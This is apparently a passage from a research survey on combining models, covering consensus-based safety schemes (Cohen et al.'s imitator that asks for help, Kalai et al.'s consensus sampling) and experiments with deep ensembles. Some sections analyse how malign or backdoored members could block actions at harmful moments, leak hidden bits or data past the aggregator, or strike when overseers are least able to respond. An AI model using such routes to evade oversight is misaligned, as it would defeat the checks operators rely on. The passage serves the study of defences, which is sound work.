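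Finding such patterns takes a lot of data, because k members can give 2^k combinations of answers. Turkmen and colleagues tried this on general-knowledge questions, using 8,000 examples to estimate the most likely right answer for each combination. The error rate was 14.1 per cent with six models and 17.1 per cent with all thirteen. An extra member can't make an ideal rule worse, since the rule needn't use its answers. But thirteen members have 8,192 combinations, more than the number of examples, so many combinations were rare or missing from the data and their estimates were poor.

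## Safety guarantees from agreement between models

If a system acts only when all its members agree, a malign member can block an output but can't choose one. Several researchers have tried to build safety guarantees on this asymmetry, using systems that act only where plausible models agree and otherwise abstain or ask a person.

Abram Demski describes the general scheme in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) and calls it the consensus algorithm. The builder collects a set of models that all fit the data, for instance by training a network 100 times from different starting points. The system gives an output only if the models agree on it, and otherwise requests feedback. The feedback eliminates models that turn out to be wrong, and new ones may replace them. If at least one model in the set is benign and always at least as accurate as the rest, a malign model can only agree with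 it or prevent agreement.

Demski does not specify how closely the models must agree, which matters when they give probabilities rather than single answers. Two algorithms do specify this, and both have proofs.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies the idea to a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Earlier theory on this problem assumed an environment that restarts, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for a program that has to learn while acting in an environment that never restarts.

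Their imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability for every action in every situation, and each has a prior weight, with the weights summing to one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to get the posterior weights. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence, since they provide no information about the demonstrator.

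The imitator then selects a top set of models. It ranks all the models by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the builder. Say four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α = 0.1, the third model would need a weight of 0.098 to stay, so only the first two do. With α = 0.01, all four stay. A smaller α can therefore keep more models in the set, which makes the system more cautious.

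Finally, for each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than one. The remainder is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead. With two models and two actions, it works like this:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ask the demonstrator |
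|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the first model is the true one, the imitator never takes an action unaided more often than the demonstrator would. Including the times the imitator asks the demonstrator, action 1 happens with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 and action 2 with probability 0.36. In general, if the true model is in the top set and the imitator asks with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator chose every action.

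The ensemble could also include a malign third model that is certain of a harmful third action. The first two models give that action a probability of zero, and the malign model gives zero to actions 1 and 2, so all three minimums are zero and the imitator always asks the demonstrator. The demonstrator picks action 1 or 2, and the malign model's weight drops to zero after it has caused one question and no harmful action.

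### What the imitator's theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues assume throughout that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models on the list, a condition called realisability. Let w be the prior weight of that true model. They proved that it stays in the top set at every step, for ever, with probability at least

1 − α/w

The builder therefore needs to set α well below w, which requires estimating w. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude lower, but say they can offer no general guidance on estimating w.

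A second theorem limits the asking. If |A| is the number of possible actions and θₜ is the chance of asking at step t, then

expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

The infinite sum of the cubed probabilities of asking can be finite only if the probability shrinks over time. The imitator may never stop asking the demonstrator, but it asks less and less often. Without this theorem, the other results would be trivial, because an imitator that always asks is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. There is a tradeoff between the two guarantees, since halving α makes the true model more likely to stay in the top set but makes the bound on asking eight times as large.

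As long as the truth stays in the top set, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. Cohen and colleagues also compared whole histories using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Over t steps, this divergence grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step falls towards zero. The exponent comes from the limit on asking. Each step can multiply the probability of an event by up to 1 + θₜ, and if the cubes of the θₜ have a finite sum, the sum of the θₜ over t steps is at most a constant times t^(2/3).

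The last theorem bears most directly on safety. If an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, the theorem bounds its probability with the imitator in charge, and the bound goes to zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. An event the demonstrator would never cause remains impossible under the imitator while the truth is in the top set.

For events that are merely rare, though, the bound is extremely weak. In an easy case with two actions, 1,000 steps, a prior weight of 0.5 on the truth and α = 0.05, an event's probability under the demonstrator must be below about 10^−4,280 before the bound on the imitator drops below 1. The theorem does establish that some guarantee exists in an environment that never restarts. Cohen and colleagues weren't sure whether the dependence on α³ could be improved.

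In a toy example, the imitator did much better than the theory requires. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients and describes a suitable restaurant by four yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² (about half a million) possible models of her. A client quits if they see strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities.

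Cohen and colleagues set α to 10^−14 and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. About three-eighths of the steps involve a request for a restaurant. The imitator asked the demonstrator 486.75 times on average, with a spread of 52.63, so it handled about 96 per cent of the requests alone. No client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The toy result is encouraging, but the setup guaranteed that the true model was on the list, and the program could track every model exactly.

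### Consensus sampling

The imitator takes the minimum over every model in its top set, so a single model that disagrees can stop it from acting. The method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) lets the builder choose how many models have to be trustworthy. It is for models that generate text or images, and it has no demonstrator.

Agreement between models offers a way to guard against harms that nobody can reliably find by inspecting an output. For example, a program can contain a hidden security flaw, and an innocent-looking picture can carry a secret message (steganography). Earlier work proved that detecting such harms is intractable in general, even for an overseer much more capable than the model. But if two models separately produce exactly the same program, a malicious one can't have inserted a flaw that the other would not have written.

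Long outputs almost never match exactly, so the method compares probabilities instead. A language model can compute the probability that it would produce any given text, including text from another model. The builder has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones, and sets a limit of R rounds. For a given prompt, the algorithm does the following.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
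2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, go back to the first step. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose three models choose among the answers A, B and U, where U is unsafe. Two of the models are safe, and the third always answers U. The builder sets s = 2 and R = 5.

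| | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Chance of acceptance if drawn | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0 |

The algorithm never outputs U, because both safe models give it a probability of zero. Each round accepts an answer with probability 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, so the chance of five rejections in a row is 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. Overall, the system answers A about 53 per cent of the time and B about 42 per cent. A system that picked one of the three models at random would output U a third of the time.

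For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. In any round, the chance of drawing an output y is the average of the probabilities all k models give it, and the chance of then accepting it is the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. Multiplying the two leaves the average of the s lowest, which can't be larger than the average over the s safest models, whichever ones they are. Summing over the unsafe outputs and over at most R rounds gives the bound.

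The guarantee doesn't require a definition of "unsafe", since the proof covers every possible set of outputs at once. But it does depend on how rarely the safe models produce unsafe outputs. If they produce hidden security flaws with a probability of one in a billion, then with R = 5 the system does so with a probability of at most five in a billion, whatever the other models do. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, contrasts this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. If jailbreaks succeed perhaps 5 per cent of the time, multiplying by 10 gives a bound of 50 per cent, which offers little protection.

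For similar reasons, the method works better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. But some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers, so the "safe" members may all fail together.

Kalai and colleagues also showed that malign members can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response through the system beyond what the safe models would reveal, or about 2.6 bits when R = 5. Like the risk bound, this applies to a single prompt. A thousand responses could carry up to about 2,600 bits, enough for a short message, and a one-in-a-billion risk also accumulates over a billion uses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and leave long interactions and agents for later work.

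### Abstention and overlap

A system that always abstains satisfies the risk bound, so the guarantee is useful only if the system usually answers. How often it answers depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It ranges from 0 for models that never give the same output to 1 for identical models. The two safe models in the table have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

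Kalai and colleagues proved that if more than half the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − Δ/s)^R

If *a* of the models are malign, Δ is the largest overlap shared by any group of *a* + 1 safe models, so with one malign model it is the largest overlap between any two safe ones. The proof again uses counting. For any output, at most *k* − *s* = *a* models can have a probability above the *s*-th lowest. Any group of *a* + 1 safe models must therefore include at least one whose probability is no higher than the *s*-th lowest, so malign models can't push the *s*-th lowest probability below the group's minimum.

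In the three-model example, the bound is (1 − 0.9/2)⁵, or 5 per cent, the same as the exact figure. With an overlap of 0.2, the bound after R rounds is 0.9^R, so the builder would need 44 rounds to get abstention below 1 per cent. Using 44 rounds also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues showed that any rule that abstains less often than this one has a higher worst-case risk.

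The main practical difficulty is that the overlap between models shrinks as outputs get longer. Suppose two harmless models differ only in style, and at each of many independent points one picks the first of two phrasings 60 per cent of the time and the other picks it 50 per cent of the time. Their overlap is 0.9 for one such choice, about 0.31 for 100 and about 0.0014 for 1,000. With 1,000 choices, an ensemble with one malign member and s = 2 would need more than 4,000 rounds to guarantee an answer 95 per cent of the time, and its risk limit would be more than 4,000 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues report that Vyas and colleagues, whose work on copyright protection inspired the algorithm, found very little overlap in experiments even between models trained in the same way.

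Assuming independent choices may be too pessimistic. Kalai and colleagues note that a good language model will probably keep the punctuation style used in the first half of a text, even if it would have started with a different one. They also suggest designing for overlap between models, for example by having several large models each write a short hint for the same small model, which then produces the final text. The small model isn't very capable alone, but it is also unlikely to hide a secret message. This design gives up some of the large models' capability and shifts much of the trust to the small one.

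Another suggestion is to multiply the chance of accepting an output by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, which raises the risk limit by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues argue that an attacker who can't see the safe models may be unable to exploit the higher limit, which is plausible but no longer a guarantee. Kalai and colleagues also illustrated the method with experiments on synthetic distributions and image generation.

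Because abstaining leaves some questions unanswered, others have looked for a version that always responds. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which tracks acceptance probabilities and adds a feedback algorithm. Cui and colleagues found that the original method abstains often and becomes highly vulnerable when someone maliciously manipulates the unsafe models. They report that their version never needs to abstain and is more robust and more useful at a similar speed.

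When fewer than half of n models are unsafe, Cui and colleagues require the group's risk to be at most n times the average risk of the safe models, plus a negligible amount. A rule that never abstains cannot always meet this requirement using only the models' probabilities for one prompt. Suppose three models are each certain of a different answer. A rule that always picks one of the three must pick some answer with probability at least a third, and that answer could come from the unsafe model. The safe models' risk would then be zero, while the group's would be at least a third. To meet the requirement, the rule needs something more, such as feedback that gradually shows which models to distrust, or an assumption that the safe models overlap.

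*Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes using agreement among several teacher models as a safeguard in distillation, where one model trains on another's outputs and can pick up hidden traits from them.

### When the set contains no good model

Both algorithms protect against malign members only if enough good ones are present. Cohen and colleagues concede that realisability can't be achieved in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They hope a close approximation will be enough. They consider it plausible, but don't prove, that if the best model on the list rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too.

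Demski doubts it. He thinks a benign model would have to be so good that malign ones never predict better than it does, and no realistic model is always right. He later gave an example in which the program imitates a woman called Sally. A benign model is right about her opinions on flowers, and a malign one is right about her opinions on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in her life, the benign model is given less weight because of an innocent mistake and may fall out of the top set. The remaining models could then agree on something harmful.

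Cohen replied that gaps in knowledge should affect malign and benign models alike, so if a malign model knows about the butter, a benign one should too. This is reasonable for an idealised program that considers every model up to some size. It is less convincing for a handful of trained networks, because nothing ensures that each malign network has a benign counterpart. Cohen did not claim to have a method of generating models that reliably includes the benign ones.

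In consensus sampling, the same problem arises when s is set too high. Suppose the builder still assumes that two of the three models are safe, but two are malign and always answer U. The two lowest probabilities then average 0.5 for U and zero for A and B. Over five rounds, the system outputs U about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for picking a model at random. With s = 1, the system would have abstained every time.

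Demski considers a training method that yields a safe system 10 per cent of the time and suggests that training around ten networks might then be enough to include a safe one. If the runs are independent, ten networks have a 65 per cent chance of including a safe one, and a 99 per cent chance takes 44. But he thinks the runs are probably far from independent. Whether a system is safe depends mostly on the training method, so if one run goes wrong, the others probably do too. Running the method 100 times would then take 100 times as much computation and add little protection.

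Cohen disagreed about both the computation required and the correlation between models. He argued that a learning program has to consider many hypotheses before it finds a good one, so it could simply keep the runners-up. He also expected any search capable of finding general intelligence to pass through diverse hypotheses. Demski answered that ordinary neural network training holds only one hypothesis at a time and improves it by gradient descent, so there are no runners-up to keep. Demski's description of training fits current practice better, and Cohen accepted that extracting diverse models from a neural network was an unsolved problem.

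Models from different developers, or trained with different methods, should share fewer flaws, which is why Kalai and colleagues recommend combining them. But this variety also tends to reduce the overlap between the models' answers, so the system would abstain more often. The builder wants models with different flaws but the same acceptable answers, and no standard training method aims for that combination.

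Agreement that comes from a shared misconception offers no protection. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical question-answering system that draws several answers and checks whether they match. On one set of questions, 13.4 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. The answers were repeated samples from one system, not outputs of separately trained models, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to a diverse ensemble. Wang and colleagues tried to detect these errors from how the agreement formed, for instance whether the samples had agreed from the start or had resolved a disagreement using evidence. This separated right from wrong agreement with a score of 0.696, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the method helps but would still miss many unanimous errors.

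### How many questions are too many?

The imitator's questions become rarer, but there could still be far too many. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen (2021) presented the algorithm to other researchers as a way to limit what a mesa-optimiser could accomplish. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, responded with a difficult case.

Suppose there are N equally plausible models of a person, only one of them correct, and N decisions to make. On each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. The majority is right on every decision except one, where the dissenter is the correct model and the others all recommend the same catastrophic action. The system can't tell which decision that is, so it has to keep asking. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the correct model. Christiano thought w was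 probably below 2^(−10^14) for an accurate model of a human being, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

Cohen accepted that the worst case is at least this bad, and that his own proven bound is even worse, but he found the example unrealistic because most wrong models are wrong in ordinary ways. He expected each early observation to rule out at least half of the competing models, so the number of questions would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Later, it would depend on the weight of treacherous models relative to that of the correct model, which he thought was manageable.

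In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for a simple case. In this case, the person's behaviour is predictable, there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and every model predicts one of them with certainty. Malign models have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true model has a weight of at least δ. The system starts by discarding every model with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weight of the surviving models that predict each action. If one action leads by more than ε, or all the surviving models predict it, the system takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the person.

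Malign models can't create a lead of more than ε by themselves, so whenever the system acts on such a lead, the benign models alone would have made the same choice. While the remaining weight is much greater than ε, the system asks a question only when the two sides are nearly equal, and the answer removes about half of the weight. That can happen only about log(1/ε) times. After that, each question removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more, so there are roughly ε/δ further questions. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the total is around 107 questions.

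Christiano agreed that this settles the matter for predictable people, and he guessed that the number would be closer to the square of ε/δ for people who act partly at random. They still disagreed about the size of ε/δ. Christiano argued that if describing a model takes a trillion bits, a benign one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Since the usual prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the ratio could then be 2^100 or more. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model would be longer, because it has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can be harder to describe than the whole, as when a short program generates a longer one and runs it. Neither had measurements to support his view.

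Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would strike. Cohen expected many of them to strike at the same especially valuable moments, so that a single question would expose them all. Christiano thought that a competent treacherous model would avoid moments when others are likely to err, since disagreement triggers a question. Cohen answered that spreading out their attacks helps treacherous models as a group by using up the operator's patience, but no single model gains from being the first to fail.

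### The power to block

Even if questions are rare, a malign member has some control over when they are asked. Demski saw this as the most serious flaw. For example, suppose a self-driving car asks for human guidance whenever its models disagree. A malign model can't steer the car, but it can disagree in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, when the person has no time to respond.

Cohen replied that the imitator learns what the person would do when called on. If a startled driver would crash, all the accurate models predict the crash, and the imitator would crash without querying the driver. Because the fault would lie in the demonstration, he proposed warning the driver a few seconds ahead, so that the system learns from someone who is already paying attention. He added that a model loses its place in the top set if it blocks agreement by making a false prediction. It can therefore trigger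 only one query, and choosing one moment out of a million for that query conveys only about 20 bits. Demski thought that a sufficiently intelligent malign model could exploit any such channel.

The theorems don't settle this dispute because the results about whole histories and unlikely events assume that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether or not the imitator asked first. That assumption fails if, for example, a person drives badly because the question surprised them. The guarantee is more useful for tasks where asking has little effect on anything else, such as drafting a document overnight, than for tasks where a delay can cause harm.

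Kosoy's rule and consensus sampling both reduce a malign model's power to block, because neither requires every model to agree. Under Kosoy's rule, a malign model with little weight can't stop an action that has a large enough lead. In consensus sampling, a minority of malign models can lower the chance of an answer, but not below the limit set by the safe models' overlap. Not requiring unanimity also means that both methods can fail outright if malign models have more weight, or are more numerous, than the builder assumed.

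### How danger depends on the share of malign members

Whether the danger rises faster or slower than the share of malign members depends on the aggregation rule. The table compares picking one of five models at random with consensus sampling over five rounds, once with s = 3 and once with s = 1. It assumes that every safe model always gives the same good answer and every malign model always gives the same harmful answer.

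| Malign models out of five | Random pick: harmful | s = 3: harmful | s = 3: abstains | s = 1: harmful | s = 1: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 87% | 13% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With a random pick, danger rises in proportion to the share of malign models. With s = 3, it stays at zero up to two malign models and jumps at three, so an operator who sees no harm can't tell whether the system has no malign models or is one malign model away from failing. The abstention rate gives some warning, but it is 13 per cent with either two or three malign models. With s = 1, the system is dangerous only if every model is malign, but a single malign model makes it useless.

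These figures also assume that the malign models produce the same harmful output. If each of three malign models only ever produced one harmful output, and no two produced the same one, the system with s = 3 would always abstain, because no harmful output would have support from more than one model.

As with accidental failures, whether independence helps depends on how many members it takes to cause harm. Suppose each of the five models has a 20 per cent chance of being malign. If these chances are independent, the system with s = 3 produces the harmful output about 6 per cent of the time. If a shared training process makes the models either all malign or all safe, the system does so 20 per cent of the time.

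The comparison reverses when one malign member can cause harm alone, and a more varied ensemble is then more dangerous. An aggregation rule controls only the outputs that pass through it, so a member with its own network connection could leak confidential data without the others' agreement. The chance that at least one of the five members is malign is 67 per cent if they are independent and 20 per cent if they are all alike.

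## Experiments with ensembles of neural networks

Researchers can't work out from theory how far the errors of real networks overlap, so they have to train the networks and measure it. Deep ensembles are a demanding test of combining models, because their members share a design and a training set and differ only in random details. In experiments, averaging such networks usually improves predictions, but researchers still disagree about whether it does anything that one larger network would not.

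### Training a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that most later work follows.

1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities, and a loss that is lowest on average when those probabilities are the true ones. Cross-entropy has this property.
2. Make several copies with different random starting weights. They recommend five.
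3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Average the copies' probabilities.

They also tried bagging, which made the results worse. Resampling leaves out part of the data, and large networks do better with more data. Random starting weights already made the members differ enough. Parmanto and colleagues found the opposite ranking on small data sets in the 1990s, with different starting weights coming last.

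The separate predictions also give a measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's average. For example, if two networks classifying a picture as "cat" or "dog" both give each animal a probability of 0.5, the disagreement is zero. If one gives "cat" 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is again 0.5, but the disagreement is about 0.74. In the first case the picture may be blurred, while in the second the training data did not determine the answer and the networks learned opposite ones.

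When the answer is a number, each network outputs a prediction and a variance. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their predictions around the mean. Two networks that predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, give a combined prediction of 12 with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested up to ten networks on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories:

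| Networks | Error rate | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five networks gave nearly nine-tenths of the reduction in error that ten did.

One experiment trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Any answer would be wrong, so the desired result was low confidence. Larger ensembles spread their probabilities more evenly over the ten digits. Dropout, a rival method that switches off random parts of one network and averages the results of many passes, stayed highly confident about some letters. The ensemble agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so ensembles may fail to flag unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones.

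### Confidence under distribution shift

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap is 0.2.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how well models stay calibrated as data drift away from the training set. They compared ensembles of ten networks with six other methods, including temperature scaling, which rescales a network's confidence after training to fit held-out data like the training set. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities to images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They also used 37 million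 records of online advertisements, in which they replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones.

The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error across the altered versions of each data set.

| | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
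| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

On images, the ensemble's advantage was largest where the distortion did the most damage. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and mild distortions but fell behind as the shift grew, so good calibration on a held-out sample is weak evidence of how a system will behave later. The image results may not generalise to other kinds of data. On the advertisements, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although it ranked the records more accurately at most levels of shift.

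Every method got worse as the shift increased. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65 per cent of the predictions they made with at least 90 per cent confidence were right.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did better only because it was bigger. They trained networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy distortion. But doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, so the wider network was still less than half the size of ten ordinary ones. This result makes size a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

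### Why random starts give different functions

Different random starting weights are enough to make two networks with the same design and data compute noticeably different functions, even when they reach similar accuracy. This is a little odd, and *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) investigated why it happens.

Fort and colleagues trained three designs of neural network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent. They also trained the most accurate design on a similar dataset with 100 categories, and a larger network on ImageNet. They saved snapshots of each network during training and counted how often any two gave different labels. Snapshots from the same run mostly agreed. The final networks from separate runs disagreed much more often, and their weights were as unrelated as two random directions.

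They then tried to get varied predictions without training more networks, by shifting the weights of one trained network in four different ways. The altered networks could lie far from the original and still give much the same answers. Those moved far enough to disagree with it lost more accuracy than a separately trained network would have. If regions of low error are pictured as valleys, separate starts lead to separate valleys, and moving around within one valley is a poor substitute. Earlier work had found curved paths between valleys along which the error stays low. The predictions still change along these paths, so two networks can have equal error without computing the same function.

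The difference was clearest on unfamiliar data. Fort and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories. On a standard scale of disagreement, networks from separate training runs scored 0.384, snapshots from one run 0.153, and the least varied of the other methods 0.034. Members that all give the same overconfident answer can't correct one another, so the greater disagreement between separate runs probably explains why deep ensembles outperformed most other methods in Ovadia and colleagues' image tests.

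Networks trained in separate runs are still not independent. If two networks each classify 90 per cent of images correctly across ten categories and their errors are unrelated, they should disagree on about 19 per cent of images. The networks that Fort and colleagues trained disagreed less than networks of the same accuracy with unrelated errors would, so they shared some of their errors.

### Would one larger network do as well?

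In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accepted that an ensemble beats its members but doubted that this was the right comparison, since anyone who has the resources for five networks can often use one bigger network instead.

They first examined disagreement as a warning. An ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = disagreement between members + average uncertainty of the members

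Here a prediction's uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. For the two networks that gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 comes from their disagreement and 0.18 is their average uncertainty. If disagreement helps detect unfamiliar inputs in a way that average uncertainty doesn't, it should be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones with the same average uncertainty.

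Abe and colleagues tested this with thirteen ensembles of five networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. As in earlier work, disagreement rose on unfamiliar images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. It rose because the individual networks were less confident, so it added little information beyond their own confidence. Exact Bayesian inference, the ideal that deep ensembles are often said to approximate, does produce a rise in disagreement beyond what the members' lower confidence explains.

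Next, they compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network that had the same average score, measuring how much each improved on a single small network for every image. The ensemble and the larger network mostly corrected the same mistakes. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles with matching scores.

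Their last test compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data across a large collection of single networks. The results fell close to a line, so one can predict a network's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data. An ensemble with special protection against shift would lie above this line. The ensembles lay on it, as did those that mixed different designs. This agrees with a theorem about very wide models that Dern and colleagues published two years later.

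Ovadia and colleagues' result with a wider network is compatible with these findings because the two comparisons differ. They showed that one particular enlargement didn't reproduce the ensemble's benefits. Abe and colleagues chose larger networks that already matched the ensemble on ordinary data, and found that these networks also matched it on shifted data. They concede that finding such a network isn't always straightforward, and still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. However, they call it dangerous to assume that an ensemble removes the weaknesses of single models under shift.

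### When voting helps

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, looked for a number that tells a builder in advance whether more networks are worth training. Their answer is the disagreement-error ratio, D, the rate at which two members give different answers divided by the members' average error rate. Let I be the share of the average error that a majority vote removes. For a problem with K categories, they proved that

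D ≥ I ≥ 2(K − 1)D/K − (3K − 4)/K

With two categories, the lower limit is D − 1. If members are wrong 10 per cent of the time and disagree on 6 per cent of cases, D is 0.6, and voting cannot bring the error below 4 per cent. If they disagree on 15 per cent of cases, D is 1.5, and voting at least halves the error.

The theorem requires a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. Roughly, cases in which a large minority of members is wrong must be at least as common as cases in which a similar-sized majority is wrong. A competent ensemble never does worse than its average member. The eight-case example near the start, in which voting raised the error from 25 to 37.5 per cent, does not meet this condition. Theisen and colleagues found that the condition held for all the several kinds of ensemble and data they checked, so voting seems rarely to raise the error in this way on ordinary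 test data.

They then measured the ratio D for different kinds of ensemble member. For networks too small to fit their training data perfectly, D was usually above 1. It peaked at the size where a perfect fit first became possible, then fell, often below 1, as the networks grew. They also fine-tuned 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, by training them further on seven narrower language tasks. D was below 1 on every task, and voting helped little. Random forests were the exception, because a tree stops growing once it fits its data and so stays at the peak. Much of the reputation of ensembles comes from trees, and it can't be assumed to apply to large networks without evidence. However, these figures concern error rates, so an ensemble with a low D might still improve calibration.

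### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Deep ensembles remain a standard method of estimating uncertainty. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes five members as common practice and identifies the main limitation as the computing resources required, which grow in proportion to the number of members. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses deep ensembles to forecast El Niño, reports that methods with better theoretical guarantees have not outperformed this simple approach.

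New kinds of network have given conflicting results. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process graphs, such as road maps. In the classic image experiments, an ensemble assigned the right answer roughly 20 per cent more probability than a single network did (about 16 per cent for five members in the ImageNet figures above). On graph classification, the gain was below 1 per cent. Ten members did no better than five, and the gain was no larger under distribution shift, where it would be most useful.

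Ensembles did much better in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026). Its networks are trained on many artificial data sets so that they can make predictions about a new table of data without further training. An ensemble of eight significantly outperformed even its best member, picked with hindsight, on all three measures. This experiment addressed a different question from Abe and colleagues', since the members were all the same size. The result does support the practical argument for ensembles that separate training runs are an easy way to use many computers at once.

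Attempts to build ensembles with fewer resources have been disappointing. BatchEnsemble's members share one set of weights, and each has a small set of its own adjustments. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need 5 million weights, while five BatchEnsemble members need about 1.01 million. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble closely matched a single network in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Its members disagreed very little, which is consistent with Fort and colleagues' experiments if the members all sit in one valley.

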